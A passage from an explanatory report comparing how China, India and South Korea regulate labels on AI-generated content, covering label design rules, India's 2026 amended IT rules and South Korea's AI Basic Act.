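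Detailed rules like these can make a bad label hard to replace. In Lin and Zhang's experiment in China, an AI label made false posts more credible. If other researchers found the same effect with the labels the law now requires, a platform could add a clarifying sentence but would need the regulator's help to change the basic design.

India's amended information technology rules, in force since 20 February 2026, also apply to platforms. Large social networks must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer and label synthetic content prominently. An earlier draft required visual labels to cover at least 10% of the image, but the government dropped this minimum. A network in India therefore has more freedom than one in China to vary a label's size, but it could not reduce Ben's label to a line he would miss.

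South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies that provide AI products or services to tell users when realistic sound, images or video are AI-generated, in a way users can clearly recognise. Like the EU's AI Act, the Act places this duty mainly on the companies behind the AI systems, so a network that only hosts the dam video would have more freedom in South Korea than in India.
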